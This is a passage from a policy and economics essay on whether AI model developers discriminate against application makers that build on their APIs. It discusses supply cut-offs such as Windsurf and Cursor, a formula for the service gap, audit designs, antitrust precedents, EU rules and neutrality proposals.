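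Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut its supply of Claude to Windsurf mainly because of Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, since it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to a direct competitor. Kaplan added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partnerships. A shortage explains why some customer had to get less, but the choice of Windsurf probably had more to do with OpenAI. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it was selling Claude Code to the same programmers. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* recounts that the takeover later failed.

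Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's release, which Anthropic called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that such testing was "industry standard" and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar. In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

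OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor relies on a contract clause that few application makers are likely to have considered when they signed. According to OpenAI's August statement, the clause gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI cited xAI's admitted breach of OpenAI's terms and an earlier breach by Twitter after Elon Musk bought that company. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks. The European Union has rules to help customers switch cloud suppliers, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that these rules don't protect customers whose supplier drops them.

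The loss may not hurt Cursor much. Cursor said OpenAI's models made up about 5% of its users' traffic, and since July it had offered Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceX's AI business.

In all four cases, the customer either trained frontier models or had an acquirer that did. None was an independent application maker that merely sold a competing product. Anthropic has kept supplying Cursor under SpaceX's ownership, although it stopped supplying Windsurf over a similar takeover. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) suggests that Anthropic values the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX more than it fears the competition. If so, a customer is safest when it has something its supplier needs, and most application makers have nothing comparable to offer.

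### Quieter ways to favour one's own product

A developer that keeps selling to a rival could answer the rival's requests more slowly, accept fewer of them per minute, limit the length of documents or hold back new features. Application makers fear all of these, but there is no public proof that a frontier developer has done any of them to an independent competitor. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Gaston Besanson, April 2026) found no public evidence that Claude Code received better service than outside tools on the same API.

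The closest thing to a case came shortly before Anthropic released the successor to Claude Opus 4.6, when developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse. Some guessed that Anthropic had moved processors to newer projects, which Anthropic denied doing deliberately. An ordinary shortage of capacity or a change in customers' requests could have had the same effect. Even if Anthropic had deliberately made the model worse, its own product, Claude Code, would have gained an advantage only if Anthropic had spared it.

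Anthropic does limit one kind of work without telling the user. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) describes the limits, citing Fable 5's system card, the document Anthropic published about the model in June. Fable 5 gives less effective help with tasks such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic can do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs, or retraining a small part of the model. It estimates that the limits affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

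These limits affect people who build frontier models, and Anthropic disclosed them in general terms. They also matter to application makers, because a developer could use the same techniques on legal or design work. A customer who received weaker answers could not easily find out why.

An assistant could also steer users towards its developer's own tools. Suppose a lawyer asks ChatGPT to review a contract, and both OpenAI's own legal tool and Harvey's plugin could do it. If ChatGPT makes the choice, OpenAI has a reason to favour its own tool. In Besanson's analysis, this bias grows when the developer's tool is more profitable, users are less attentive and it is harder to check how the assistant chose. This too is so far only a fear. Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction by letting users of its office assistant pick Claude for several kinds of work, perhaps because it faces both competition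 and regulators. Cursor's extra charge for Claude does favour the models of Cursor's owner, but customers can see the charge in the price list.

Developers have kept their best models from some customers. OpenAI refused to give Cursor its Astra model, and in April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. Withholding a model specifically to beat application makers is still only a fear. 龙 reports that some investors have warned start-ups that Anthropic might do this, and adds that Anthropic would probably then face a large antitrust investigation.

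### When worse service would pay

Suppose a developer earns a margin of $6 a month on each subscriber to a rival application that uses its model, and $14 on each subscriber to its own application. If it worsens the rival's service and 200,000 of the rival's 1 million subscribers leave, it loses $1.2 million a month. To recover that, it needs about 86,000 of them, or 43%, to subscribe to its own application. That is a lot to expect unless its application is the obvious alternative, because some will choose a third product and others will stop using such tools.

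The larger risk is that the rival notices and moves all its requests to another model. The developer then loses $6 million a month and gains nobody, because the rival's service is good again. Suppose that, if the rival didn't notice, half of the 200,000 would switch to the developer, for a net gain of $200,000 a month. Even a 4% chance of losing the rival's business would make the plan unprofitable on average.

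People who predict absorption expect thin API margins, which would change this calculation a good deal. If competition between models had cut the developer's margin on the rival's subscribers from $6 to $1, the developer would break even if only about 7% of the subscribers who left the rival switched to its own product, and losing the rival as a customer would cost it $1 million. If half of them switched, worse service would be profitable unless the chance of losing the rival was above about 55%.

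However, the competition that makes margins thin also makes it easy for customers to switch developers. The three largest American developers are entering the same markets, so they might all exclude the same kind of product. But each would have to forgo revenue from customers the others had turned away, and Brookings notes that those customers could use Chinese open-weight models instead.

A developer is therefore most likely to gain from giving a rival worse service when the rival can't easily detect it or has invested too much in one model to leave. Besanson examines the second possibility over two periods. In the first, the developer serves everyone equally well, and application makers spend money building around its model. In the second, it worsens their service until they are almost better off leaving. If moving to another model would cost a firm $5 million, the developer can impose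 nearly $5 million of harm before the firm leaves. Some firms will foresee this and never build the product.

### A formula for the service gap

Besanson's main model has one developer, which sells access to its model and also has its own application. It chooses how good a service to give itself and how good a service to give each rival, where service covers speed, reliability, limits and features. Users then choose among the applications according to quality, price and personal taste. The difference between the two levels of service is

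gap = (1/γ) × [α · m · D · (1 − D + R) − p · ρ · η / q]

Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service, and the rest comes from the application maker's own work. The developer earns a margin m on each user of its own application, which has a share D of the market, and each rival has a share R. A rival pays a price p for API access and receives a level of service q. The chance that a rival uses the developer's API is ρ, and η measures how strongly that chance depends on service. If η is 0.5, 10% worse service lowers the chance by about 5%. γ measures how quickly costs rise as service improves.

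The first term in brackets is what the developer gains when users move to its own application because its service has improved or a rival's has become worse. The second is the API revenue it loses when rivals leave. The gap therefore widens when the AI model matters more to the application's quality, or when the developer earns more on its own application. It narrows when the API price is higher, because rivals are then worth more as customers, and when rivals are more willing to leave. Since the economic model has only one developer, η has to represent both firms that close and firms that would move to a competing developer.

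D matters because, in this type of model, people who abandon one application spread across the alternatives in proportion to how popular each already is. In the earlier example, the developer would need to have as customers about 43% of all the people who don't use the rival, including those who buy no such product. A newcomer with a small share would mostly send the rival's users to other companies.

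Poor service also leads a rival to put less work into its product, because with fewer users it earns less from each improvement. The rival's users then get a less carefully made application as well as a slower model.

### The company figures do not follow from the formula

Besanson uses the model to rank actual companies and reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, the highest, and 0.20 for OpenAI. These would be large gaps, since service runs from 0 to 1, but the formula can't produce them with the values given.

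For Google, α is 0.8, m is 0.4 and γ is 1. Market shares can't add up to more than 1, so D × (1 − D + R) is at most 0.5, which it reaches when Google and a single rival each have half the market. The gap is therefore at most 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, even before subtracting any lost API revenue. Besanson assumes 20 equal rivals, which lowers the limit to about 0.084. OpenAI's limit with a single rival is 0.1875, which is also below the reported figure.

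The problem gets worse when both levels of service are calculated from the values Besanson assumes for the API price and rivals' behaviour. Google would give itself a service level of at most 0.08 and its rivals about 0.16 or more. Besanson considers it implausible that a developer would serve rivals better than itself, so the sensible reading is that these values produce no gap. The ranking is also supposed to depend heavily on how many products each company owns, but that number doesn't appear in the formula.

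Besanson calls the results a comparison of risks, not an estimate, and says that many inputs are judgments. That is a fair warning about the inputs, but it doesn't explain results that the formula can't produce. The reasoning about what makes discrimination profitable is still useful, but the claim that Google has the strongest incentive, followed by OpenAI, needs other evidence.

### Sending the same request twice

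Direct measurement would be better than any of these calculations. Besanson proposes an audit that sends identical requests to the developer's own application and to its public API at the same time of day, and compares their speed, errors and limits. The auditor would repeat this for months, in different regions and on different price plans, to distinguish lasting differences from the effects of a busy week. The auditor would need to treat published limits, measures against abuse and discounts for large customers separately, because they can cause differences for ordinary reasons.

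The auditor should compare the slowest answers as well as typical ones. Suppose most answers take two seconds by either route, but the slowest one in a hundred takes eight seconds in the developer's application and twenty through the API. The averages would be close, yet programmers who send hundreds of requests a day through the API would often have to wait that long.

The two routes always differ somewhat, because the developer's application adds its own instructions, searches for documents, stores common answers and may have tools that the API lacks. An auditor can supply the same instructions and documents on both sides. Tools are harder to handle, because reserving a useful tool for the developer's own application may be the kind of discrimination the audit should find. Besanson would allow a small gap between the two routes, partly to cover measurement error.

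An audit from an ordinary API account would also miss worse service aimed at one company. To detect that, the auditor would need to send requests through that company's account. Even then, ordinary test questions might not reveal a narrow restriction. Fable 5's limits apply to about three requests in ten thousand, so a test would have to include the kind of work they affect. Application makers can do some of this testing themselves. Spellbook, for example, could repeat its contract-review tests each month to see whether a model was getting worse, but it couldn't tell from those tests alone whether the developer's own legal tool had got worse too.

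### What a merger gains and gives up

A developer that buys an application maker no longer has a reason to serve that maker's application badly. The November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* examines when such a merger leaves everyone better off. It compares the merged company's greater effort, which the absorption argument relies on, with the value of the option to switch to a rival's model later.

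Suppose a legal-software firm could spend $3 million adapting a model to its work and earn $5 million more as a result. If half of the $5 million goes to the developer in usage fees, the firm keeps only $2.5 million, so it won't adapt the model. If the firm and the developer merge, there is no fee, so the merged company adapts the model and gains $2 million, leaving running costs aside. The next year, another developer releases a model that would cost only $2 million to adapt, but the merged company has to adapt its own model again. If the first year's experience has brought that cost down to $3 million, being unable to switch costs the company $1 million, and it is still $1 million better off overall. If the experience was of little use and the cost is $6 million, being unable to switch costs it $4 million, and it is $2 million worse off overall.

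In the full analysis, a merger benefits profits, users and total welfare when experience with one model makes later work on that model much cheaper, and can harm all three when it doesn't. Legal software and coding may well differ here. A firm that has built its own tests and document search can probably reuse most of them with a new model, while one that has learned to work around a particular model's mistakes has to start again.

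SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was less restrictive than the merger in this analysis, because Cursor still offers Claude. But the merged company in the analysis chooses to drop its rivals' models, whereas OpenAI withdrew its models from Cursor because of the merger. An application maker that sells itself to one developer will therefore probably lose access to some other developers' models, even if its new owner wants to keep them.

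The same analysis describes another way a developer could quietly discourage an independent customer from leaving. Some of the documentation and tools that make its model easier to adapt would also help the customer move to a competitor, so the developer may publish less. This makes the customer's current work harder, but it makes switching even harder. Where the customer's experience matters more than documentation and tools, the developer does better to charge a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns things that are useful only with that model. Customers would welcome the low fee, but it would also discourage them from leaving.

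### Safety limits and foreclosure

Some limits on access have a serious safety reason. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its customers in April 2026, it kept the stronger Claude Mythos Preview for about a dozen partners in its Project Glasswing programme. Mythos was much better at cybersecurity tasks, and the same skill can help an attacker break into a system or a defender repair it. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so nearly all of them could use only the weaker model.

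Restricting a model to a few partners can be good for society even when the developer profits from it. Suppose a general release would cause $10 billion of expected damage, and the restriction prevents 60% of that. If excluded customers lose $2 billion, the restriction is worthwhile because it prevents $6 billion of harm. But if it prevents only 1% of the damage, because attackers have other models that are just as good, customers lose $2 billion to prevent $100 million of harm. Outsiders can see who is excluded but can only guess how much harm the restriction prevents.

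Besanson therefore looks at how the developer runs the programme. Under this analysis, the developer should publish its reasons in advance, admit every firm with a similar legitimate need, including competitors, and state the technical conditions for a wider release. Glasswing met all three requirements in April, and its partners included Google and Microsoft. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but Besanson developed this part of the analysis in response to Glasswing, so the fit is unsurprising. The promise of a wider release proves little until the developer has met its own technical conditions and either opened access or explained why it has not.

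Two further checks would help. The first is whether the developer's own applications have the ability it denies to others. If Anthropic sold a security product that ran on Mythos while refusing the model to other security firms, the safety argument would explain why it refused unknown firms, but not why it refused established firms that could take the same precautions. The second is whether the restriction is broader than the danger requires. Anthropic weakened Fable on cybersecurity tasks and sold access to its other abilities, so a developer would need a good reason to withhold a whole model from a design software company because of cybersecurity risks.

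A government can also cut off customers' access to a model. Awesome Agents Weekly's *SpaceX buys Cursor for $60B, Fable 5 goes dark* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic's most capable models offline worldwide. A customer that loses a model this way has no reason to blame the developer. But in the staged releases that the Trump administration has urged, it may still matter who chooses the first customers and whether the developer's own products have to wait like everyone else's.

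Protection against copying is the hardest case because the safety and commercial reasons for it are nearly the same. In distillation, a company trains a model on a better model's answers and cheaply gains much of the better model's ability. Anthropic warned in August 2026 that the copy could have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The copy would also be a cheaper competitor. 龙 reports that a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is basically impossible. Supporters of open-weight models argue that distilled copies can also help people defend themselves against attacks.

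If restrictions can only slow copying, a developer should have to show that a particular restriction slows it enough to matter. OpenAI has some reason to worry about Cursor, since the breach xAI admitted was training on OpenAI's output. Cursor handles a large stream of code, corrections and test results that would be valuable for training Grok, and IDC thinks this risk justifies looking closely at who owns a customer. But IDC also expects the withdrawal to strengthen Codex by removing one of the best other ways to use OpenAI's models for coding.

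IDC notes that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI then has a contract with each programmer, which should make misuse easier to trace. But before the sale, requests made with a personal key also went through Cursor's servers. If they still do, SpaceX may be able to collect some of the same material, and the change will have made Cursor less convenient while leaving copying possible.

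EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned, from November 20, to screen outside services that give their users direct access to its models. Screening could catch services that help others copy the models. Depending on how OpenAI defines direct access, it could also give the company influence over the routing software that lets customers switch to its competitors. Which services OpenAI approves should help show its motive. If it rejects services with poor controls, whatever else they sell, it is probably worried about misuse. If it approves careless resellers and rejects careful ones that also offer Claude and Gemini, safety would be a poor explanation.

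## What antitrust law forbids, and the rules proposed for AI

Suppose a developer sells its model to a legal-software firm for two years, then launches its own legal tool and ends the firm's contract. The firm's chances of success in a legal challenge would depend on how much power the developer has in the market for models, and on whether the firm sues in the United States or complains in Europe.

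The main American law on conduct by a single firm, Section 2 of the Sherman Act, applies only to firms that have monopoly power or are close to gaining it. Courts rarely find such power in a firm with less than half its market. In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids firms from abusing a dominant position. Courts there presume dominance at a market share of 50% and sometimes find it below that. As long as several developers sell similar models, the legal-software firm could easily fail to prove monopoly power or dominance. Its case would be stronger if one developer pulled ahead, or if a court accepted a narrower market, such as models good enough for complex legal work. German law also protects firms that depend on a supplier and have no reasonable alternative, even if the supplier isn't dominant.

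### Refusing to supply a competitor

American law usually lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. In 1978 it offered Highlands such a small share of the revenue that Highlands refused, and the joint pass ended. Highlands then tried to build its own package by buying Aspen Skiing's lift tickets at full price, but Aspen Skiing wouldn't sell them. Highlands' share of local skiing fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Aspen Skiing because it had ended a profitable arrangement and turned away a paying customer without a convincing business reason.

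*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) showed how narrow this exception is. A 1996 law required Verizon to lease parts of its telephone network to competitors. Verizon filled their orders late, and a law firm that was a customer of one competitor sued. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim, reasoning that Verizon had never chosen to sell these services, so its reluctance revealed little about its motives. The court also worried that firms would build less if they had to share the results, and that judges would set prices and terms poorly.

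*Novell v. Microsoft* (2013) is closer to the legal-software firm's situation. While preparing Windows 95, Microsoft gave outside firms early access to code that let their programs extend the Windows file browser. It then withdrew support for that code. Novell's word processor WordPerfect, a competitor to Microsoft Word, came out late. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for Microsoft. Novell had to show that Microsoft had given up short-term profit in a way that made sense only as a means of harming competition, but Microsoft had expected to gain immediately by selling more of its own office software.

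The developer in the example resembles Aspen Skiing more than Verizon, because it chose to supply the firm and still sells the same model to others at published prices. But if it quickly wins the firm's clients, it has not given up profit in the way *Novell* requires. The claim is even weaker if API margins are thin, because the developer then gives up almost nothing by ending the contract, and a judge can't infer a motive from so small a loss.

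A developer could also keep selling its model to rivals, but at a price that leaves them no profit. Suppose it offers a coding subscription for $20 a month, and a typical subscriber uses $35 worth of the model at API prices. An independent code editor company that pays those prices would lose money matching the subscription, however well run it is. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a firm with no duty to supply a rival has no duty to leave it a margin, unless the firm's own retail price is illegally low. EU courts treat such a margin squeeze as an abuse in itself. They ask whether the dominant firm's retail business could make a profit if it paid the price the firm charges others.

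### The two Microsoft cases

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) concerned Microsoft's campaign against Netscape's browser, a potential threat to Windows. Microsoft's licences stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer, and the company mixed the browser's code with Windows code so that users couldn't easily delete the browser. Microsoft also made deals with internet providers and threatened to stop producing Office for Apple's computers.

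The appeals court in Washington set out a test in which the plaintiff must first show that the conduct harmed competition, not just one competitor. The defendant can then offer a genuine business justification, and the plaintiff can rebut it or show that the harm outweighs it. Most of Microsoft's restrictions failed the test. The government had to prove only that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have helped it keep its monopoly, not that Netscape would have succeeded.

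The court overturned a lower court's order to split Microsoft in two. It also declined to treat tying the browser to the operating system as automatically illegal, because adding functions to a platform can help users. The government then dropped the tying claim. Under a settlement approved in 2002, computer makers could hide Internet Explorer and promote other browsers, and Microsoft had to disclose more of its interfaces. The settlement came too late for Netscape, but Firefox and Chrome eventually overtook Internet Explorer. People still disagree about how much the settlement helped them.

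In 2004, the European Commission found that Microsoft had illegally tied its media player, which defeated RealNetworks, to Windows. The Commission had to show that Microsoft was dominant in operating systems, that the player was a separate product, that customers couldn't get Windows without it, and that the bundle restricted competition. It fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without the player and to disclose information that rival server software needed to work with Windows. An EU court upheld the decision in 2007.

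Microsoft had sold 1,787 copies of the unbundled version by its own count in 2006, about 0.005% of its European sales of Windows XP. The decision allowed Microsoft to charge the same price for both versions, so computer makers had no reason to choose the one with fewer features.

An order to offer Claude or ChatGPT without its legal tools would probably do just as little for Harvey. An effective remedy would make the smaller package cheaper, but a regulator would then have to set the discount. Restrictive contracts are easier to challenge. If Anthropic had a monopoly and enforced its clause against building competing products, a court could apply the American *Microsoft* test to that clause without redesigning any product.

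### Google's treatment of its own services

In *Google Shopping*, the European Commission found in 2017 that Google had placed its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results and demoted competing services. On average, even the best-placed competitor appeared on the fourth page. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The court considered the circumstances, including Google's very large share of searches, competitors' need for its traffic, and users' habit of clicking on the first results, and did not hold that self-preferencing by a dominant firm is always illegal. The Commission did not have to prove that access to Google was indispensable, because Google let competitors appear but treated them worse.

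Google had to treat its competitors equally, so it let them bid for places in its shopping box. Hundreds of comparison services took part, but many complained that they had become little more than advertising agents and that the clicks went to shops. In 2024 the Commission opened another case about self-preferencing in Google's search results.

This ruling best fits an assistant that chooses between its developer's tool and an outside one. If most European lawyers worked through ChatGPT, and it sent contract reviews to OpenAI's tool even though Harvey's was just as good, the Commission could make a similar argument against OpenAI. If ChatGPT were only one of several popular assistants, Harvey could reach lawyers through the others.

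The US antitrust case over Google search has directly affected AI products. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI assistants had begun to compete with search. But he barred exclusive distribution contracts for both search and the Gemini app, though Google may still pay for default placement. Google also can't make phone makers install Gemini as a condition of offering its app store, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

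The Gemini restriction is unusual because it limits envelopment before it has succeeded. But the restriction rests on Google's proven monopoly in search, and no court has found that OpenAI or Anthropic has a monopoly.

### Access to a platform built for others

EU law used to offer little help to a firm whose supplier refused it access. Under the *Bronner* ruling of 1998, the firm generally had to show that access was indispensable and that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the firm. The 2025 Android Auto ruling removed much of this burden for platforms built for other companies to use. Google had refused to make an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million.

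The Court of Justice held that if a dominant firm developed its platform for others to use as well as itself, refusing access to an outside app can be abusive even when access isn't indispensable. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to customers. The firm may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it may have to build what the app needs within a reasonable time, and it can charge an appropriate price. Google published a template for electric-car charging apps during the dispute.

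A model API is a platform built for others to use, so this test would favor the legal-software firm if the developer were dominant. The firm wouldn't have to show that it would fail without the model, and the developer would need a better reason for refusing access than the launch of its own legal tool.

The Commission is now testing a similar argument against Meta. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. From January 15, 2026, only Meta's own assistant remained. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among the assistants people had been able to use. In March, Meta let competitors return for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee was so high that it worked as another ban.

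On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and is only the second temporary order of this kind under the EU's current antitrust rules. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes Meta's conduct as an apparent refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI would get for free a service that many European companies pay for.

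Lawyers disagree about what the Commission still has to prove. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* notes that withdrawing access is easier to condemn than refusing it in the first place, but predicts that the final decision will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to other assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* discusses a parallel Italian case and argues that the Android Auto ruling already covers the ban because Meta built the interface for outside businesses. This seems the better reading of the ruling, though Meta can reply that it built the interface for airlines and shops to talk to customers, not for companies to distribute competing assistants.

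Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm representing it. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. Steptoe notes that a court suspended an earlier temporary order, against the data company IMS Health, within months of its issue in 2001.

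### What the Digital Markets Act leaves out

Ribera defended the early order by saying that the market could tip before an investigation ended. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that has applied since 2023, addresses this problem by setting duties in advance for "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated for particular services, such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026). The seven included Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

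Some DMA duties would closely match application makers' complaints. A gatekeeper may not unfairly rank its own products above others', or use business customers' private data to compete with them. The rule on private data could stop a model supplier from studying its customers' API use to decide which markets to enter.

But the Commission decided in April not to revise the law. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* confirms that generative AI will not join the list of covered services for now. The think tank ICLE says an AI company can therefore become a gatekeeper only if its product fits an existing category. The Commission says on its *DMA Review* page that it will assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which are already on the list. That category might cover ChatGPT, but an API through which software companies pay to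 use a model is not obviously a virtual assistant.

Cloud services are also on the list. In June the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be covered, and a final decision is expected by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*. The duties might then apply to models that customers rent through those clouds, but not to models they buy directly from Anthropic. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, but that law deals mainly with illegal content and risks to the public.

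In July the Commission ordered Google under the DMA to give other companies' assistants the same access to Android features as its own. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. The Commission has therefore protected AI assistants from companies that control phone platforms and messaging services, and OpenAI is among those that benefit. It has not yet protected application makers from the developers whose models they rent.

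### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Authorities can act earlier against mergers, because American law lets them challenge a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, as Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* reported. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for publishing and downloading open-weight models, the kind that Cursor, Harvey and Intercom adapted to reduce their dependence on developers.

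The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese summary of the same Reuters report, describes a wider investigation that began under President Biden. Officials want to know, for example, whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment. Such an offer could be tying. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds.

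Nvidia couldn't easily keep open-weight models from application makers, since anyone with a copy can usually host it elsewhere. It could more plausibly make Hugging Face's tools work best with its own chips. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that ten civil-society groups raised this concern in a letter to European authorities, fearing that dependence on a few models would give way to dependence on one company's chips.

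The EU may not be able to review the deal. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million. The Commission did review Nvidia's purchase of another small company, Run:ai, in 2024, but Nvidia challenged that review, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026. A similar limit could also prevent a review when a developer buys a promising application maker that still has few sales.

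### Welcome the entry, forbid the discrimination

Many critics of the AI developers would still let them offer applications. Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, and Wheeler, a former chair of the American telecommunications regulator, have both proposed neutrality rules for AI models. They argue that developers should be free to build and sell their own tools but not to use their control over models against competing tools.

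The proposed rule would forbid unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A developer couldn't cut off a customer for competing with it, slow the customer's service while speeding up its own product, or use the customer's data to build a copy of the customer's product. The precedents are the duties that lawmakers once imposed on railways and telephone companies. The rule would help the legal-software firm more than antitrust law does, because the firm wouldn't have to prove that the developer had a monopoly or had harmed competition across the market.

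Their main example, Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, is less convincing. They describe it as a dominant supplier shutting off a competing application, but every known cut-off involved a company that trains frontier models, or one that such a company had bought or planned to buy. Lawmakers would need to decide whether the rule protects these companies too. If it does, Anthropic may have to sell Claude to OpenAI. If it doesn't, the rule might have changed none of the cases that made it seem necessary, although it could still discourage less visible discrimination.

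Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* proposes four more detailed rules. A developer would have to:

- give outside applications the same quality of service as its own;
- disclose how its assistant chooses between its own tools and others;
- sell access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a standard borrowed from patent licensing;
- explain who gets a restricted model and under what conditions others will get it.

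The first rule covers slow or limited API service, the second covers an assistant that steers lawyers to its developer's tool, and the fourth covers programmes like Glasswing. Besanson would apply them to suppliers that customers measurably rely on and that have the motive and the means to discriminate. The estimated benefit is tens of billions of dollars a year, but it depends on rough assumptions like those behind the service gaps that the formula couldn't produce. The case for the rules therefore has to rest on the reasoning about incentives.

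Equal prices are harder to define than equal service. A developer can charge its own application the same $35 that it charges everyone else, but because it is paying itself, it can keep selling the application for $20 while competitors lose money. A useful pricing rule would therefore need something like Europe's margin-squeeze test, and the regulator would have to look at the developer's costs.

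Even perfect neutrality would not prevent envelopment. Microsoft could have treated Real's software fairly and still given away its own player with Windows. Similarly, a developer could give Harvey excellent service and still include its own legal tool in every subscription. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether one sees the bundle as a service to customers or a threat to competition.

### Separating models from applications

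Structural separation would go further and forbid a company that sells models to other businesses from owning applications that compete with them. In 1906, the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railway that owned a coal mine could favour its own coal. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have suggested separation as one option for AI. Separation would remove the motive to discriminate against competitors, so nobody would have to check for discrimination by measuring response times or studying an assistant's choices.

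Models and applications are harder to separate than coal and rail transport, because ChatGPT is both an application and the main way many people use OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had to sell ChatGPT, the new owner could still choose OpenAI as its supplier, and the two firms would then have to negotiate every change that affected both. A narrower rule could allow a general assistant but forbid a separate legal product, though the next model might enable the assistant to review contracts anyway.

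Separation would also prevent mergers that help users by encouraging more work on adapting a model. It would make sense if discrimination were common, serious and impossible to detect, but the public evidence so far doesn't show that.

### Investment, audits and safety

Developers' best argument against neutrality, taken from *Trinko*, is that firms invest less when they must share the benefit. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to train, and the developer expects to earn $9 billion from API sales and $4 billion from applications before that cost. If neutrality reduces the application profit to $2 billion, the model is still worth training, but at $500 million the developer would lose money. However, a neutrality rule takes away only the profit that comes from treating competitors worse. If the developer's applications succeed mainly because they are good, most of the $4 billion will remain.

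The rule might also increase investment by application makers, who would have less reason to fear that a supplier would turn against them. Nobody has measured either effect in AI. A strict rule, like the Android Auto ruling, could give developers another reason never to offer their newest models through an API. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring access to every model, but that would be much closer to the forced sharing the Supreme Court warned about.

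Telephone regulation gives some idea of what auditing would involve. When Verizon filled its competitors' orders late, regulators imposed $13 million in payments and made it report on its performance. They could do this because a permanent regulator already had rules about access and could count late orders. AI services have more features to compare, and developers change them constantly. A regulator could keep the cost down by auditing only the largest suppliers and checking only a few things that customers can't test, such as whether the developer's own application gets priority when computing capacity is short.

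Limits on access for safety reasons are the hardest part to write into a rule. A developer may need to cut off a customer within hours if its account is being used for cyberattacks, or refuse a powerful model to a firm with poor security. The harm may occur before the developer can prove its case to a regulator, but if it only has to mention safety, it can exclude any competitor it likes. Ramzanali and Wheeler's word "unjust" leaves room for genuine safety measures but doesn't settle who must prove what.

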